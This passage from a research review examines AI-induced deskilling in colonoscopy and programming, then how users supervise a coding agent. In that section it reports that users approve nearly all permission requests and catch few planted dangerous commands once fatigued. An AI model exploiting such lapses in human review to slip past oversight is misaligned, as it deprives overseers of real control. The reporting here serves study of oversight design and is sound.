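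Neither trial had a group in which the model decided alone, so neither shows whether human judgment made the results worse. The researchers at the Nigerian clinics could have tested this quite easily, because a doctor was going to see every patient anyway. They could have asked the model for its own complete plan, based on the worker's notes, and had the doctor compare it with the other two plans.

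## What repeated use does to the user: colonoscopy and programming

Most trials of AI advice last an hour or an afternoon and treat each person's ability as fixed. At work, people use the same tool for months, and they may get worse at whatever they stop practising. If so, the result of comparing people with and without AI depends on when researchers measure their unaided performance.

With repeated use, an experienced person may lose a skill, which researchers call deskilling, and a beginner may never acquire it. Most of the clinical evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, while experiments with programmers mainly test how people learn something new.

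### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI software can mark possible growths in the video. In 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points.

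*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

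The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. If this is the mechanism, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because performance can fall without a loss of ability. The doctors in Budzyń's study had an average of 27.6 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have recognised every adenoma they looked at but searched less of the bowel.

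Whatever the mechanism, a fall in unaided detection affects how much a hospital gains from using AI only some of the time. Let $L$ be the fall in the unaided rate, $G$ the difference between examinations with and without AI once doctors are used to it, and $a$ the share of examinations with AI. The change in the overall detection rate is then

$$\Delta = aG-L.$$

If $G$ is 8.1 points, as in the trials, and $L$ is 6, the hospital gains only if it uses the AI in more than 74% of examinations. In Poland, after the software arrived, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, so $G$ was only 2.9 points and no value of $a$ would have made up for the loss. A trial that began then would still have reported a benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the gain in published trials may come from comparison groups weakened in this way.

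### What else changed in Poland

Patients were not randomised between the two periods, and there was no comparison centre without the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the four centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger on average, although a larger share were men, who tend to have more.

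The results with AI give some support to these explanations. Although AI usually raises detection, the doctors' detection rate with it was 3 points below their old unaided rate. One might expect this if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or if the doctors searched less carefully both with and without AI.

The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start fell the most, which could happen if those rates had been partly due to luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

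So the study gives good reason to look for deskilling, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across, not just those in which the doctor found an adenoma.

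| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had access to it, but neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is consistent with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

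Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured unaided performance after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harm may therefore be temporary. Two other differences could explain why the results differ. The Norwegian trial excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a loss confined to the smallest growths. Such a loss is plausible because the Polish doctors' detection rate for advanced adenomas did not change. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while it was on. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

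The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first on average, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and that the doctors who were already good at detection improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, but here too, many things besides AI could have improved the doctors' work over three years.

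AI might even help to train beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better independent colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study had only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and confirmed that AI helps trainees and less experienced doctors while it is on. It named AI's effect on their later unaided work as the priority for research.

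Repeated use may also have effects within a single day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* (2026) compared doctors' first three examinations of the day with their later ones at a Montreal hospital. The detection rate fell from 49.9% to 39.9% with AI, but stayed at about 40% all day without it. The doctors may have grown tired of the alerts and begun to dismiss them, which again points to attention more than to lost knowledge.

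### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when an AI helps them. They did the work at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding tool, so the result went against the company's commercial interest. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once.

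The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code, and debugging (finding out why code fails).

According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67% ($d=0.74$, $p=0.010$). The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17, so one of these figures is slightly off. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, although four developers without AI ran out of time on the second program. Developers without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

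The gap was largest on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. A developer who relies on AI-written code needs debugging skills to work out what is wrong with it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
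|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

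The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who worked without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. But the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who repeatedly asked it to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost, so the table can't show that asking for explanations would have helped them.

Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, and one hour with a new library is weak evidence about effects over a career. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which can do a whole job from one instruction, because writing a question to a chat assistant at least makes a developer think about the problem.

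### Explanations and finished answers

Other experiments have found similar losses. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. On one task, those with AI took about half as long. Immediately afterwards, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of those without it. At a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the other group.

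AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who benefited were mainly those who asked the assistant for explanations of concepts. Those who had it write text for them did better only as long as they could use it. The same review reports a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

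In all these studies, as in Shen and Tamkin's, participants chose what to ask the AI, although the researchers decided who had access to it. The pattern is consistent enough to take seriously, but people who ask for explanations may simply be more eager to learn.

Evidence over longer periods has the same limitation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked in their practice records for signs of a way of working associated with AI. Most users with stronger signs tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not hold for those on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, those who shifted more towards that way of working tended to perform better without AI. The paper's interpretation is that contests without AI select people who use it to supplement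 their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising.

An employer who sees only AI-assisted work can't tell these two kinds of user apart. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores with AI overstated how well they did in a later test without it. In that later test, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

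### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has finished a job, so its user mostly supervises. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed how people supervise its own agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.)

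Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so the rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. The data don't show how many mistakes users missed.

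Newer figures suggest that approving each step was never very effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Airport screeners have much the same problem, because nearly everything they check is harmless. (Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, so the decline may not be entirely due to repetition.)

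Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command, because users know what they want done even if they can't read the code. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people review plans better. Still, because human attention is limited, a designer would do better to have people review a few plans than hundreds of commands. Anthropic has since made an automated check of each action the default on most of its subscription plans for individuals and teams.

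Even a user who interrupts at sensible moments has to understand the work well enough to notice a problem. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, linked incomplete checking of AI-written code with a poorer understanding of it. It also found that seniority doesn't reliably make someone good at working with AI. Supervising an agent may therefore improve some skills, such as knowing when to step in, while weakening the understanding of the code that those skills depend on.

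### Designs meant to preserve skill

Regular unaided practice, which airlines might use to keep up pilots' manual flying skills, may not prevent a decline in doctors who use AI. In the second period, the Polish doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without AI. If AI really caused their detection rate to fall, working without it about half the time didn't prevent this. Unaided practice may do more for a skill that fades from disuse than for attention that slackens when people are used to having help. The results of such practice also show whether people can still do the work.

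A requirement to work without AI can also be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after the researchers made the instructions stricter. A hospital can switch off the software for everyone on a given day, but a software company would have to block tools that its developers can open in another window.

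In another design, people attempt the work before they see any AI output. The medical trials of this design measured the accuracy of the final answer, not what doctors could do months later. The closest evidence on learning comes from Shen and Tamkin's study, where the seven developers who wrote their own code scored 65% and the two who had the AI write the code first and then studied it scored 86%. The groups were small and self-selected, so these scores are weak evidence about which order is better.

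More evidence supports explanation on request, but the people who benefited had chosen to ask, and someone with a deadline probably won't ask. A designer could make the tool give hints or explanations by default instead of finished code. Anthropic notes that the major AI services already offer learning modes.

| Design | Closest evidence | What a better test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided practice | Unaided detection fell in Poland despite it | Random assignment to different amounts of practice |
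| Attempting first | Developers who wrote their own code scored 65%, but chose to do so | Random assignment of the order, and a test months later |
| Explanation on request | Better unaided scores among those who asked for explanations | Random assignment to explanations or finished answers |

Researchers are also trying designs that respond to the user. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback on their own thinking reduced how much of it they handed to a language model. This is promising, but it doesn't yet show that people who do more of the thinking keep their skills. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) describes an AI tutor that adjusts its help to what the learner does, so that people who are managing well have to do more themselves.

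### Skills that people may no longer need

Some of these losses may not matter. Few people can still do long division quickly, and calculators have made this harmless. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less as AI tools spread.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some support to this view. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and hard evidence, such as passing tests, confirmed it. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached this standard 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Knowledge of the subject made more difference than occupation. Across all kinds of work, novices at the task reached the standard 15% of the time, and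 people with at least intermediate expertise 28% to 33%. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know which rules a script must follow and notice when it breaks one.

These figures come from an AI model's reading of the transcripts, and code that passes tests can still have hidden faults. The figures suggest that people can direct an agent successfully without being able to write code, but someone may still need to be able to check it.

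The argument that a lost skill no longer matters holds only if nobody relies on a person to use that skill when the machine fails or to judge the machine's output. This is usually true of remembering the exact form of a command. It isn't true of debugging if a developer is supposed to approve the agent's code, or of detecting adenomas if doctors sometimes work without the software or are expected to notice what it misses. A hospital could let the skill of detecting adenomas lapse if the software alone found at least as many as it does with a doctor's help, and if the hospital postponed examinations whenever the software was down. An airline can't let manual flying lapse in the same way, because a crew can't postpone a landing when the automation fails.

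A skill may also matter because practicing it teaches another one. The accountant who catches a script's mistake probably learned the rules by applying them by hand for years. If agents do that work for the next generation of accountants, employers will have to find another way to teach them the rules.
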